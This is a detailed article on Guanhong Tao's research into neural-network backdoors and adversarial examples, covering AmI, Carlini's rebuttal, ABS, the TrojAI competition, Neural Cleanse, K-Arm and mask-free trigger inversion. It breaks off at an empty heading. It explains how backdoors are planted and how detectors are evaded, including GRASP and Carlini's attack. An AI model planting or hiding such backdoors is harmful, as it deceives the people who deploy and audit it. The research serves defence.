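# Guanhong Tao: from doctoral research on neural-network backdoors at Purdue to the University of Utah

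## Tao's career and first research at Purdue, to 2019

Guanhong Tao is an assistant professor in the Kahlert School of Computing at the University of Utah, where he works on the security of machine-learning systems. He was previously a doctoral student of Xiangyu Zhang at Purdue University in Indiana. Much of his research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours in an AI model that appear only when the input contains a particular pattern. Zhang (2024), in a CV dated 24 February, reports that his team placed first in 13 of 18 rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition to find backdoored models.

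Tao's first major paper, presented at a prominent conference in 2018, was about detecting inputs that someone has altered to fool an ordinary model, a problem related to backdoors. A few months later, an outside researcher reported that he could reduce the method's detection rate to zero.

### Career and honours

Tao was active in research before Purdue. His old Purdue home page, *Guanhong Tao*, lists reviewing work back to 2014, and most of the early entries are for journals and conferences on web services and distributed computing. The earliest paper on his Purdue publication list is MalPat, written with Zibin Zheng, Ziying Guo and Michael R. Lyu. It looks for patterns in the use of permission-related Android functions that separate malicious apps from harmless ones. The paper came out in March 2018, when Tao was already at Purdue, but the work presumably predates the move, since none of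 the three co-authors appears on his later papers there.

According to Purdue University's directory, Tao joined the computer science department in fall 2017 as a graduate student and research assistant. One more Android paper followed in October 2018, about which protections guard which system functions. His first-author work then shifted to neural networks.

The end of Tao's doctorate is harder to date. Purdue gave him a student prize in April 2023, and the University of Utah's *Faculty* list has an entry for him as assistant professor dated 2 July 2024. It is unclear whether he held a postdoctoral post in between. Zhang's Purdue home page, *Xiangyu Zhang*, lists former doctoral students with graduation years up to 2024 and former postdocs up to 2023. Tao is in neither list, but this is weak evidence, since the page already shows a course for fall 2024 and Zhang may not have updated the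 lists. None of the Purdue pages gives a thesis title or graduation date for Tao, and none describes him as a postdoc. The simplest reading is that he went straight from student to faculty, though a postdoc of less than roughly fifteen months is also possible.

As a student, Tao shared two paper awards, both listed in his Purdue University publication list. BDA, a method for working out which instructions in a compiled program depend on which others, won a 2019 Distinguished Paper Award from the programming-languages group of the ACM, the main professional society in computing. Tao was third of six authors. FLIP, a defence against backdoors in federated learning (where many parties train one model without pooling their data), won best paper at AROW, a 2022 workshop on adversarial robustness. Tao was second of eleven authors.

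Tao alone received the Maurice H. Halstead Memorial Award, which recognises a Purdue student for software engineering research and comes with $5,000 and a plaque. The department announced it on 17 April 2023 but calls it the 2022 award (Purdue University, *Awards and Scholarships in the Department of Computer Science*, 2023). Zhang, who nominated Tao, credited him with 20 papers in five years, five of them as first author, and the department cited contributions to "software architecture and design as well as software analysis". The five first-author papers in Tao's directory entry are all about neural networks, so the citation looks odd at first, but it makes more sense given how Zhang's group thinks about neural networks.

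### Adversarial examples and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make an untampered model get it wrong. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher, with alterations so faint that the paper magnifies them fifty times to make them visible in print. A person still sees Isla Fisher in the altered picture, but VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, identifies her as the actor A.J. Buckley.

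A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a fault in the model itself. Liu's thesis from the same Purdue group, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, describes models that behave normally on regular inputs but switch to one specific label when the input carries a special pattern. Suppose whoever trained a face-recognition network had added photographs of many different people to the training data, each with a small yellow square in the corner and all labelled A.J. Buckley. The finished model would recognise everyone correctly until somebody held up a yellow square (the trigger), when it would output Buckley's name (the target).

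A defender who receives only the finished model has never seen the square, but can search for it using trigger inversion. For each label, an optimisation procedure searches for the smallest change that, when laid over many different faces, makes the model give them all that label. If most names require a large change and Buckley's requires a few pixels, the defender has grounds for suspicion. This is not proof of tampering, because some weaknesses of this kind also exist in normally trained models that nobody tampered with, as Zhang notes on his Purdue University page.

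### Neural networks as programs to debug

Zhang came to AI from software debugging. His doctoral thesis, finished in 2006, was on dynamic slicing, a technique that starts from a wrong value in a program's run and works backwards to the statements that influenced it. His group applied the same approach to neural networks, on the premise that they are programs too.

In this view, neurons are state variables and layers are phases of execution. Each layer computes its neurons' values by multiplying the previous layer's values by a matrix, then applying a function that determines which values pass on. The matrices hold what the model learned in training. A "model bug" is a mistake in how people built the model, such as biased training data or a poorly chosen structure, that shows up as low accuracy or vulnerability to adversarial examples. Zhang argues on his Purdue University page that fixing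 these bugs should resemble ordinary debugging, where developers inspect the intermediate values, find where things go wrong, and repair them.

Tao still argues along these lines. In a statement for his profile at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he compares AI with conventional software and calls for "software and systems perspectives" on how people design and deploy AI.

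The analogy is weak in one respect, since neurons, unlike program variables, don't have meanings that someone chose. The group's working assumption that each neuron denotes some abstract feature therefore needs checking case by case. A debugger that relies on these meanings has to find them first, which was the aim of Tao's 2018 paper.

### *Attacks Meet Interpretability*

Tao wrote the paper with Shiqing Ma, Yingqi Liu and Zhang for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They argued that because Fisher's eyes, nose and mouth are practically the same in the altered photograph as in the original, something else must have led VGG-Face to identify her as Buckley. Their method, AmI, checks whether the network's answer to a picture rests mainly on features that a person could recognise, and treats the picture as adversarial if it does not.

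AmI first finds the neurons that go with each facial feature, called its witnesses. Software outlines the features in a handful of training photographs and a person labels them. For the nose, AmI then pastes other people's noses onto a base photograph and measures how much each neuron's activation (its output value) changes. Neurons that change by more than the median for their layer become candidates. This selects too many, since a neuron can react to a new nose without having much to do with noses. So AmI also does the reverse, pasting the base photograph's nose onto other faces and keeping the neurons that change by no more than the median. The witnesses are the neurons that pass both tests, by majority vote over ten photographs.

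Tao and colleagues wanted a two-way link in which the neuron changes whenever the nose changes, and only then. The "only then" part is hard to test directly, because raising a neuron's activation does not produce a new nose in the image. The reverse swap instead tests the contrapositive, which is easier to check: if the nose stays the same, the neuron should stay the same.

The procedure leaves fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in any layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons. To test whether the witnesses indicate that a feature is present, the authors trained a small classifier to detect the feature in a picture from the witnesses' activations alone. Its accuracy was 93.5 to 99 per cent on the dataset it had trained on and 84.5 to 97.5 per cent on a dataset of different people. This is decent evidence that the witnesses carry information about noses and eyes, but it doesn't show whether the network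 uses that information to identify a person.

AmI next builds a second version of the network, without any retraining. In each layer it shrinks the non-witness neurons whose value $v$ exceeds the witnesses' mean $\mu$:

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\cdot v$$

and enlarges every witness:

$$v' = \epsilon\cdot v + \left(1-e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\right)\cdot v$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values, and the constants are $\alpha=100$, $\beta=60$ and $\epsilon=1.15$. The authors picked $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ using 100 unaltered photographs. The value of $\beta$ turned out to matter a good deal. A smaller $\beta$ makes AmI amplify the witnesses more. A witness one standard deviation above the minimum grows by a factor of about 1.17 at $\beta=60$ and about 1.33 at $\beta=5$. In some layers AmI also trims the edges off the non-witness neurons' activation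 maps and stretches what remains back to full size, which blurs them further.

Every incoming picture then goes through both networks. If they name the same person, AmI accepts the picture. If they disagree, AmI flags it.

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack, with 100 altered pictures for each. Some attacks put a patch or a pair of patterned glasses on the face, and others spread faint changes across the image. AmI caught 94 per cent of the altered pictures on average, and 85 per cent of those with glasses, its lowest rate. It wrongly flagged 9.91 per cent of unaltered photographs, and 8.97 per cent of 1,000 photographs from a separate celebrity dataset. Feature squeezing, a leading detector at the time, compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the picture's colours and smoothing it. In the same tests it caught 55 per cent of altered pictures and wrongly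 flagged 23.32 per cent of unaltered ones.

Tao and his co-authors also tested AmI with parts of it switched off one at a time. Weakening the non-witnesses without strengthening the witnesses caught 94 to 97 per cent of the patch attacks, while strengthening alone caught 8 to 19 per cent. Leaving out the witnesses for one feature, such as the nose, hardly changed detection but raised false alarms to between 18 and 27 per cent. It looks as if the witnesses mostly serve to prevent false alarms on unaltered pictures, while weakening the non-witnesses catches the attacks. If so, AmI may have been detecting that the network's answer to an altered picture is fragile, rather than that the answer lacks a reason a human would recognise. Attackers need not produce fragile answers, and the seven attacks in the test were all existing ones designed without AmI in mind.

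### Carlini's rebuttal

In February 2019, Carlini (2019), then at Google Brain, published a short reply, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, with the one-word abstract "No." He had co-designed three of the seven attacks in Tao's test. He reported that AmI's detection rate fell to 0 per cent on untargeted attacks, which succeed if the system gives any wrong name. AmI flags nearly 10 per cent of unaltered photographs, so it was more likely to flag one of those than one of his adversarial images. His attack took no account of AmI, and he chose it to show that even a very weak adversary could evade the defence.

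The note covers only untargeted attacks, so it does not formally challenge the figures for targeted attacks, in which the adversary wants one particular wrong name. But Tao's paper had reported detection rates of 90 and 91 per cent for its two untargeted attacks, and those rates were no longer much evidence of safety.

Carlini was unsure what to test because the paper lacked a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do and how far the attacker may change the input. He reported that the authors told him in personal communication that they had meant a bound of 0.01 on the change to any pixel, about one per cent of the brightness range. He pointed out that the paper never gave this figure and that almost all earlier work allowed three times as much. His attack still succeeded within the 0.01 bound.

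Carlini advised researchers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence, since the attack may simply have been done badly. "It is exceptionally easy to fool oneself when evaluating adversarial example defenses," he wrote. Tao's paper is an example, because it showed only that its detector stopped seven existing attacks, run in a particular way. People want a defence to stop attacks nobody has tried yet, and the closest anyone can get to testing that is to try hard to break the defence. Tao and his co-authors deserve credit for making this possible by releasing their code, which Carlini thanked them for and built on.

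### Later re-tests

Years later, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) re-ran both the defense and the attack and thought they could partly rescue AmI. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, they accused Carlini of "fundamental evaluation flaws" because he had counted only the altered pictures that slipped past the detector. (The first author is Qian Ma, not Tao's co-author Shiqing Ma.) The objection is mistaken because an attacker needs only one picture that gets through and can discard the rest, so a security test should measure whether such a picture can be found reliably. A later version by two of the three, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), drops the accusation.

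The remaining problem from the re-tests is with AmI's settings. Ma and Ye ran the released code with the published $\beta=60$ and got far lower detection rates than the original paper reported. They could match its figures only by choosing a different $\beta$ for nearly every attack.

| Attack | Detection in Tao and colleagues | Ma and Ye, $\beta=60$ | $\beta$ that matches the original |
|---|---|---|---|
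| Patch (two targets) | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Glasses (two targets) | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| One-step untargeted (FGSM) | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Multi-step untargeted (BIM) | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye infer that the original authors tuned $\beta$ for each attack without disclosing it. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because if changing $\beta$ moves the detection rate from 19 per cent towards 100, some value will give 97, whatever the original authors did. Results in the re-test also shifted with the operating system and software framework, so a difference in set-up could explain part of the gap. Either way, a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot choose $\beta$ to suit it.

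The rescue causes too many false alarms. With $\beta=5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 of the Carlini-style pictures that fooled VGG-Face, which Ma and Ye present as a success. By their own counts, it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 pictures that VGG-Face had named correctly, or 92 per cent. Those pictures were failed attacks, not clean photographs, so the figure is not quite a false-alarm rate for everyday use. But catching every successful attack is weak evidence that the detector works when it flagged nearly every picture.

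Tao was third author on two more neural-network papers in 2019, both on his Purdue University list. NIC, in February, was another attempt to detect adversarial examples. It used an idea from software checking called an invariant, which is a condition that holds whenever a program runs properly. ABS, in November, scans a finished model for backdoors by stimulating its neurons and measuring how the output changes.

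## The Purdue team in the TrojAI program, 2019 to 2026

### ABS

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, is named after a nineteenth-century technique in which researchers apply an electric current to part of a brain and watch how the person or animal reacts. It applies a similar technique to neural networks. Yingqi Liu led the work, and Tao was a co-author. Unlike AmI, which looked for suspicious pictures, ABS looks for suspicious models. It assumes the defender has the finished model and one clean picture per label, but no training data and no idea what the trigger looks like.

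ABS runs a clean picture through the model and records every neuron's activation. It then varies one neuron's value while holding the others in its layer at their recorded values, and measures how each label's score changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is normally 20, and raising it to 70 sharply increases the score for "car" whatever the picture shows. One would expect this if someone had trained the model to answer "car" whenever a yellow square appears, since the model needs some internal signal for the square.

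In networks with the common ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, the curve relating a neuron's value to a label's score consists of straight pieces and can be calculated exactly. But the number of pieces can grow as fast as $N^k$ for $k$ layers of $N$ neurons, and the exact calculation took hours on a complex network. ABS therefore samples the curve, adding points where it bends.

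To find suspect neurons, ABS measures how much each neuron can raise each label's score. It keeps the smallest rise across all the pictures, because a backdoor should work on any picture, while an ordinary neuron may matter for only some. ABS then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest rises among the labels, because a neuron for an ordinary feature often raises several labels at once.

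The ten top-ranked neurons are only candidates, because there may be no real picture that produces the activation value in question. For each one, ABS uses optimisation to search for a small patch that raises that neuron's activation without changing its neighbours'. This tends to fail in a normal model, because many neurons respond to the same parts of the picture. If ABS finds a patch, it pastes the patch onto clean pictures not used in the search and counts how many the model then classifies as the target.

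Liu and colleagues tested this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, with seven network structures and six datasets. On the backdoored models, the patches changed the classification of 77 to 100 per cent of the pictures, and in most cases at least 90 per cent. The paper presents these figures as detection rates, which is a little misleading because they are averages of how well the patches worked, not the share of models that ABS caught. Its figures for Neural Cleanse, the leading earlier scanner, do give the share of models caught, which was mostly 60 to 78 per cent when the scanner had the full training data and the trigger covered about 6 per cent of the picture. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly, but ABS was probably the better scanner at that trigger size, since its scores for clean and backdoored models hardly overlapped.

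Some clean models also scored high. In models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ABS found patches resembling antlers that made the models classify up to 80 per cent of pictures as deer. Nobody had planted these backdoors; the models had learned to rely on antlers because most of the deer in the training photographs had them. Such inherent backdoors became a recurring problem in TrojAI.

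The paper came out nine months after Carlini's note on AmI, and this time the group tested attackers who knew about the defence. These attackers trained their models with an extra penalty to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still detected every one of these models, but it had to examine 40 suspect neurons instead of 10. Liu and colleagues concede that a cleverer attack might violate their central assumption that stimulating a single neuron is enough to expose the backdoor.

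### How a TrojAI round worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, presented TrojAI to possible contractors in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. IARPA wanted tools that could inspect the finished model, the same situation ABS assumes.

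IARPA paid several research teams to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the models and ran the public leaderboard, which was also open to outsiders. For each round, NIST trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and published some of them with labels showing which had backdoors. It kept a test set on its own servers, where the teams' programs ran without internet access. Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they could have tuned their programs to the test set by trial and error. NIST kept a separate holdout set to check for this. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models.

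A detector gave each model $i$ a probability $p_i$ of having a backdoor. NIST scored the answers by cross entropy, where $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and a detector that answers "50 per cent" for every model scores 0.693. The target for Round 1 was 0.3465, which a detector would reach by giving the right answer a probability of about 71 per cent for every model. Zhang writes on his Purdue page that a round ended once any team reached the target, and that the next round often started immediately.

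Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, told the teams that the program was moving straight on from Round 2, partly because of "concerns over false positives". The Purdue team's chapter of the final report attributes many of those false positives to inherent backdoors like the antler one. Round 3 used the same design, but NIST added adversarial training, in which a model also learns from adversarial examples.

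Cross entropy penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The program eventually switched its main measure to AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The first four rounds covered only image classifiers. In 2021 NIST moved to text, with models that judged the sentiment of a passage, picked out names or answered questions. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, followed in 2022. NIST then added security tools, such as a classifier for malicious PDF files, and game-playing agents. The program did not include large language models until April 2024 because it needed models with downloadable weights, and Meta's LLaMA had been among the first of these. The published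 training sets also shrank, from 1,000 models to 12 or fewer for language models, partly to push teams towards methods that did not need hundreds of examples.

### The team's record

Zhang's CV lists 13 first places in 18 rounds, but only through February 2024. Guangyu Shen, another of Zhang's doctoral students, gives a later, undated count of 14 first places in 20 rounds on a personal home page. The two counts are consistent if the team won one of the next two rounds.

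The team was first called Purdue-Rutgers and later Purdue-UMass, probably because Shiqing Ma, Tao's co-author on AmI, took a post at Rutgers University after finishing at Purdue in 2019 and then moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Zhang names IARPA among the funders of his projects, which had received over $13 million from all sources by February 2024.

The final report allows a partial check on the wins. In it, Reese and colleagues tabulate the scores of three teams that used trigger inversion: Purdue, Indiana University and SRI International, a research institute in California. They list scores for the Purdue team in 12 rounds.

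| Round | Kind of model | Purdue AUC | Purdue cross entropy | Best other cross entropy listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | 0.91 | 0.30 | none |
| August 2020 | Image classifier | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.47 (SRI) |
| December 2020 | Image classifier | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.37 (SRI) |
| February 2021 | Image classifier | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.34 (SRI) |
| March 2021 | Text, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.31 (Indiana) |
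| April 2021 | Text, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.79 (Indiana) |
| May 2021 | Text, names | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.51 (Indiana) |
| September 2021 | Text, questions | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.60 (Indiana) |
| January 2022 | Text, summaries | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.48 (SRI) |
| August 2022 | Object detector | 0.96 | 0.17 | none |
| February 2023 | Object detector | 0.93 | 0.28 | none |
| April 2024 | Language model | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.28 (SRI) |

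The CV's count covers eleven of these rounds, and Purdue has the best or only cross-entropy score in ten of them. At least three of the 13 wins must therefore have come in rounds where the table has no Purdue score. That is quite possible, because the table omits detectors that worked in other ways. However, it also omits the outside teams that might have beaten Purdue.

Purdue is the only team in the table for June 2020, but NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that a team called IceTorch came first on the holdout models, with a cross entropy of 0.22. Perspecta, the contractor through which the Purdue group seems to have entered, was second with 0.28. It is unclear whether Zhang counts Round 1 as a win, since the leaderboard ranked teams on the test set, not the holdout set. The claim that the team was usually at or near the top is well supported, but the exact number of wins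 comes from the team's own count.

### What TrojAI found

Detectors in the program mostly took one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models, particularly when known clean and backdoored models were available for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were hard to distinguish from the other weights. The other approach, trigger inversion, was slower, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful in the competition, and it gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds.

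How NIST trained the models affected which approach worked. Weight analysis suited models that NIST had fine-tuned from a public original, because a detector could subtract the original's weights and study what had changed. Trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch, where there was no original to subtract.

Some detectors worked well on unseen models. In Round 1, several teams beat the target on the holdout models. SRI built a detector for game-playing agents that scored an AUC of 0.99 in one game world and 0.98 in a randomised version of it, without retuning. Adapting detectors to a different kind of AI was much harder. The general idea might still apply, but each new domain took the teams a good deal of work.

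An object detector proposes many boxes in each picture, so a backdoor scanner has far more combinations of object, box and label to search. The Purdue team found that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would need about 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. The team built ODSCAN, which drops unpromising boxes and label pairs early and finishes in a few hundred seconds. Its success depended on a fair amount of knowledge about object detectors, little of which would help with, say, a PDF classifier.

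From 2022 the program also worked on removing backdoors, and here the results were worse. NIST scored a repair by what it called fidelity, where ASR is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

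A perfect repair with no loss of accuracy would score 1. In a late-2024 snapshot of the language-model round, the best entry scored 0.52, and the sample program that NIST gave teams to show the format scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

They are even more pessimistic about language models, which they call a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete. Purdue and SRI both achieved a perfect AUC in April 2024, but that round had only 12 test models. Every trigger was a fixed string of text with a fixed reply, and NIST included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. An attacker could instead use a topic as the trigger, or accept a backdoor that works only occasionally.

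The final report recommends that organisations using AI have a dedicated team or certification body test models before deployment. It also advises them to check where data and models come from, filter inputs and monitor models in use, rather than rely on scanning alone.

### From winning rounds to checking real models

According to NIST's *Results* page, leaderboard scores describe a detector's performance on one dataset and do not indicate its general quality. This caution applies to the Purdue team's scores.

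One reason is that half the models in a round had backdoors, while presumably very few in ordinary use do. A detector with an AUC of 0.92, typical for Purdue, might catch 84 per cent of backdoored models while flagging 16 per cent of clean ones, which is a strong result in a round. But if only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, the same detector, run on 1,000 models, would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 158. It could still help decide which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

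The teams also had labelled examples from the same production line as the test models, which a defender in the field would not have. NIST chose its backdoors from a varied but planned set, so the Purdue scanners did not face an attacker who had studied them. Researchers have since tried that kind of attack too. GRASP, a method for strengthening backdoors that the final report describes in the Purdue-UMass chapter, evades gradient-based trigger inversion while keeping the backdoor effective. Tao is listed fifth of its eight authors on his *Publications* page. The group therefore helped show how its own main approach could fail, much as Carlini, an outsider, had done for AmI.

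### Who did what

The Purdue methods in the final report by Reese and colleagues include K-Arm, which speeds up trigger inversion for image models; PICCOLO, for text models; ODSCAN, for object detectors; and BAIT, for language models. The teams wrote their own chapters of the report, so its praise for these methods comes largely from the Purdue team itself.

Yingqi Liu led ABS and co-led K-Arm and PICCOLO with Shen. According to Zhang's page, which dates from about 2024, Liu finished the doctorate in 2023 and joined Microsoft as a research scientist. Shen co-led all four methods from K-Arm to BAIT, and so links more stages of the competition than anyone else. In September 2026 Shen joined Google DeepMind to work on reducing misbehaviour in the company's most advanced models.

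Siyuan Cheng shared the lead with Shen on ODSCAN and BAIT, and Ma was a co-author on ABS and all four later methods. The final report's author list, from January 2026, still lists Cheng at Purdue and lists Ma at the University of Massachusetts.

Tao's part is harder to determine. Tao was third author on ABS, K-Arm, PICCOLO and ODSCAN and fourth on BAIT. Shen's page marks equal contributors on the four later papers, and Tao is not among them. Zhang's CV credits the wins to the team as a whole and lists him as its leader. The final report's authors include Zhang, Shen, Cheng and Ma, but not Tao or Liu. It would be fair to call Tao a regular contributor to the methods behind the team's results over nearly the whole competition, but not the leader of any one method or the winner of any particular round. Tao's first-author paper on trigger inversion came out in June 2022.

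## Recovering and removing backdoors in image models, 2021 to 2024

### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion originated outside the Purdue group. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gave it the form that most later scanners built on, including ABS and much of Tao's next work.

In Neural Cleanse a trigger has two parts. The pattern $p$ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to apply that colour. Pasting the trigger onto a picture $x$ gives a new picture $x'$:

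$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 0 the original pixel stays, where $m$ is 1 the pattern replaces it, and where $m$ is 0.1 the pixel gets a faint tint. To look for a backdoor with target $t$, the scanner takes a set of clean pictures and solves

$$\min_{m,p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the model under inspection and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives $x'$ a high probability of belonging to $t$. The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ measures the trigger's size by summing all the mask values, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to size. Without this penalty, the search could cover each picture with a photograph of the target.

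The scanner repeats this search for every label and looks for a trigger much smaller than the rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has ten labels and the searches return triggers of size 9, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 72. The median is 60.5, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 8.2. The smallest trigger is 51.5 below the median, so its outlier score is about 6.3, well above the usual cut-off of 2. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, it would have scored only about 2.7, because the 9 itself lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

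A cut-off of 2 is fairly low. If the trigger sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, each label would have about a 2.3 per cent chance of being that far below the median, and roughly one in five clean ten-label models would be wrongly flagged.

### K-Arm

Neural Cleanse is also slow. Finding a backdoor that works on every picture takes one search per label, but some backdoors work only on pictures of one class, and to find those the scanner has to try every ordered pair of labels. A model with 23 labels has 506 pairs. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model within 15 hours, in a competition that allowed about ten minutes.

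Running every search briefly and continuing only with the most promising few can miss the true target, because early results are unreliable. In a sample of backdoored TrojAI models, the true target had the smallest trigger after a short warm-up in only 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

K-Arm borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with limited coins must decide which slot machines to keep playing. Each label or pair is a machine (an "arm"), and a play is a short stretch of optimisation. After two plays on every arm, K-Arm picks an arm at random 30 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the arm $l$ with the highest score:

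$$A(l)=\frac{\lVert m_l^{\text{first}}\rVert_1-\lVert m_l\rVert_1}{T_l}+\frac{\beta}{\lVert m_l\rVert_1}$$

The first term measures how fast the trigger has shrunk since the first one that worked, where $T_l$ is the time spent so far. The paper prints the subtraction in reverse, which would reward slow progress and is presumably a mistake. The second term rewards triggers that are already small, with $\beta$ set to 100,000. A clean label often starts well and then gets stuck, and another arm overtakes it. The random picks give a neglected target another chance.

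Shen and colleagues added two refinements. Pre-screening drops labels to which the model rarely gives a high score on clean pictures, on the theory that a backdoor slightly raises the target label's score even when the trigger is absent. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels, this cut the arms for universal backdoors from 1,000 to 20. The symmetry check distinguishes backdoors from classes that merely look alike. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, so if a small trigger turns one traffic sign into another and an equally small one turns it back, the signs are probably just similar.

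The comparison below covers clean and patch-trigger models from the training sets of TrojAI rounds 2, 3 and 4. Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model in each round.

| Scanner | Accuracy, rounds 2 / 3 / 4 | Seconds per model, rounds 2 / 3 / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 62% / 71% / 79% | 1,527 / 1,435 / 525 |
| K-Arm | 76% / 79% / 82% | 1,957 / 1,740 / 1,624 |
| K-Arm, pre-screening | 75% / 79% / 80% | 141 / 166 / 111 |
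| K-Arm, pre-screening and symmetry | 89% / 91% / 89% | 341 / 291 / 204 |

Pre-screening accounts for most of K-Arm's speed and the symmetry check for a large part of its accuracy, although the paper concentrates on the bandit scheme. The basic version was slower than ABS. In about a tenth of the backdoored models sampled, the true target's trigger never became the smallest, however long K-Arm ran.

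### Tao's search without a mask

K-Arm selects which search to run next, but each search still uses the Neural Cleanse method. Tao's main contribution was a new search method to replace it. He, Shen and colleagues described the method in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, which they presented as a talk at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in June 2022.

They traced the problem to the product $m\odot p$ of the mask and the pattern. At a pixel where the mask is 0.05, even a large change in the pattern's colour barely alters the image, which gives the search little information about which colour would work there. Whether raising the mask helps depends on the pattern's current colour. The search can therefore get stuck at a combination of mask and pattern that changing either one alone can't improve.

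In practice, Neural Cleanse tends to spread faint tints over most of the picture. In one test on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels, it produced a trigger to make a clean model classify planes as dogs. The trigger changed 725 pixels and worked on 66 per cent of pictures. Most of the changes were slight, but the success rate fell quickly once the authors trimmed the trigger to about 150 pixels. Their own method found a 39-pixel trigger that worked on 83 per cent.

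That method has no mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two unbounded variables, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening:

$$x'=\text{clip}\Big(x+\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_p+1\big)-\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_n+1\big)\Big)$$

The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, 255 is the largest possible pixel value, and "clip" keeps the result within the valid range. The size penalty is a sum over pixels of similar curves:

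$$\sum_{\text{pixels}}\max_{\text{colours}}\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\tfrac{b_p}{10}+1\Big)+\sum_{\text{pixels}}\max_{\text{colours}}\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\tfrac{b_n}{10}+1\Big)$$

The flat ends matter most. A wide range of $b_p$ values produces practically no change on the left and full change on the right, so a pixel that the trigger doesn't need can stay at the left end. The slope between them still lets a pixel move to the other end if the search put it at the wrong one.

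A simpler design would use one curve per pixel, running from full darkening to full brightening. "No change" would then lie in the middle, on the steepest part of the curve, where the search can hardly ever settle. In a test on the plane-to-dog example, the search changed all 1,024 pixels with one curve, but only 39 on average over ten runs with two curves, which is good evidence that the representation itself makes the difference.

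On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the new triggers changed between 432 and 822 pixels out of about 50,000, while those from Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000. The new triggers worked on 62 per cent of unseen pictures, compared with 42 per cent for Neural Cleanse, and took about four minutes to find instead of nine. They were also more robust to small changes to the picture. Rotating it by two degrees left most of the Neural Cleanse triggers with almost no effect.

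The gain in actual scanning was much smaller. Tao and colleagues put the new search into K-Arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI models, half of them backdoored. Accuracy, already close to 90 per cent, rose by 2 per cent. That is about six models, a small enough difference that chance could explain much of it. The new search did better on backdoors with no fixed patch. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture, had evaded Neural Cleanse, which gave the four public WaNet models outlier scores between 1.03 and 1.74. The new search gave them scores between 2.25 and 3.15, all above the cut-off.

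### Inherent backdoors

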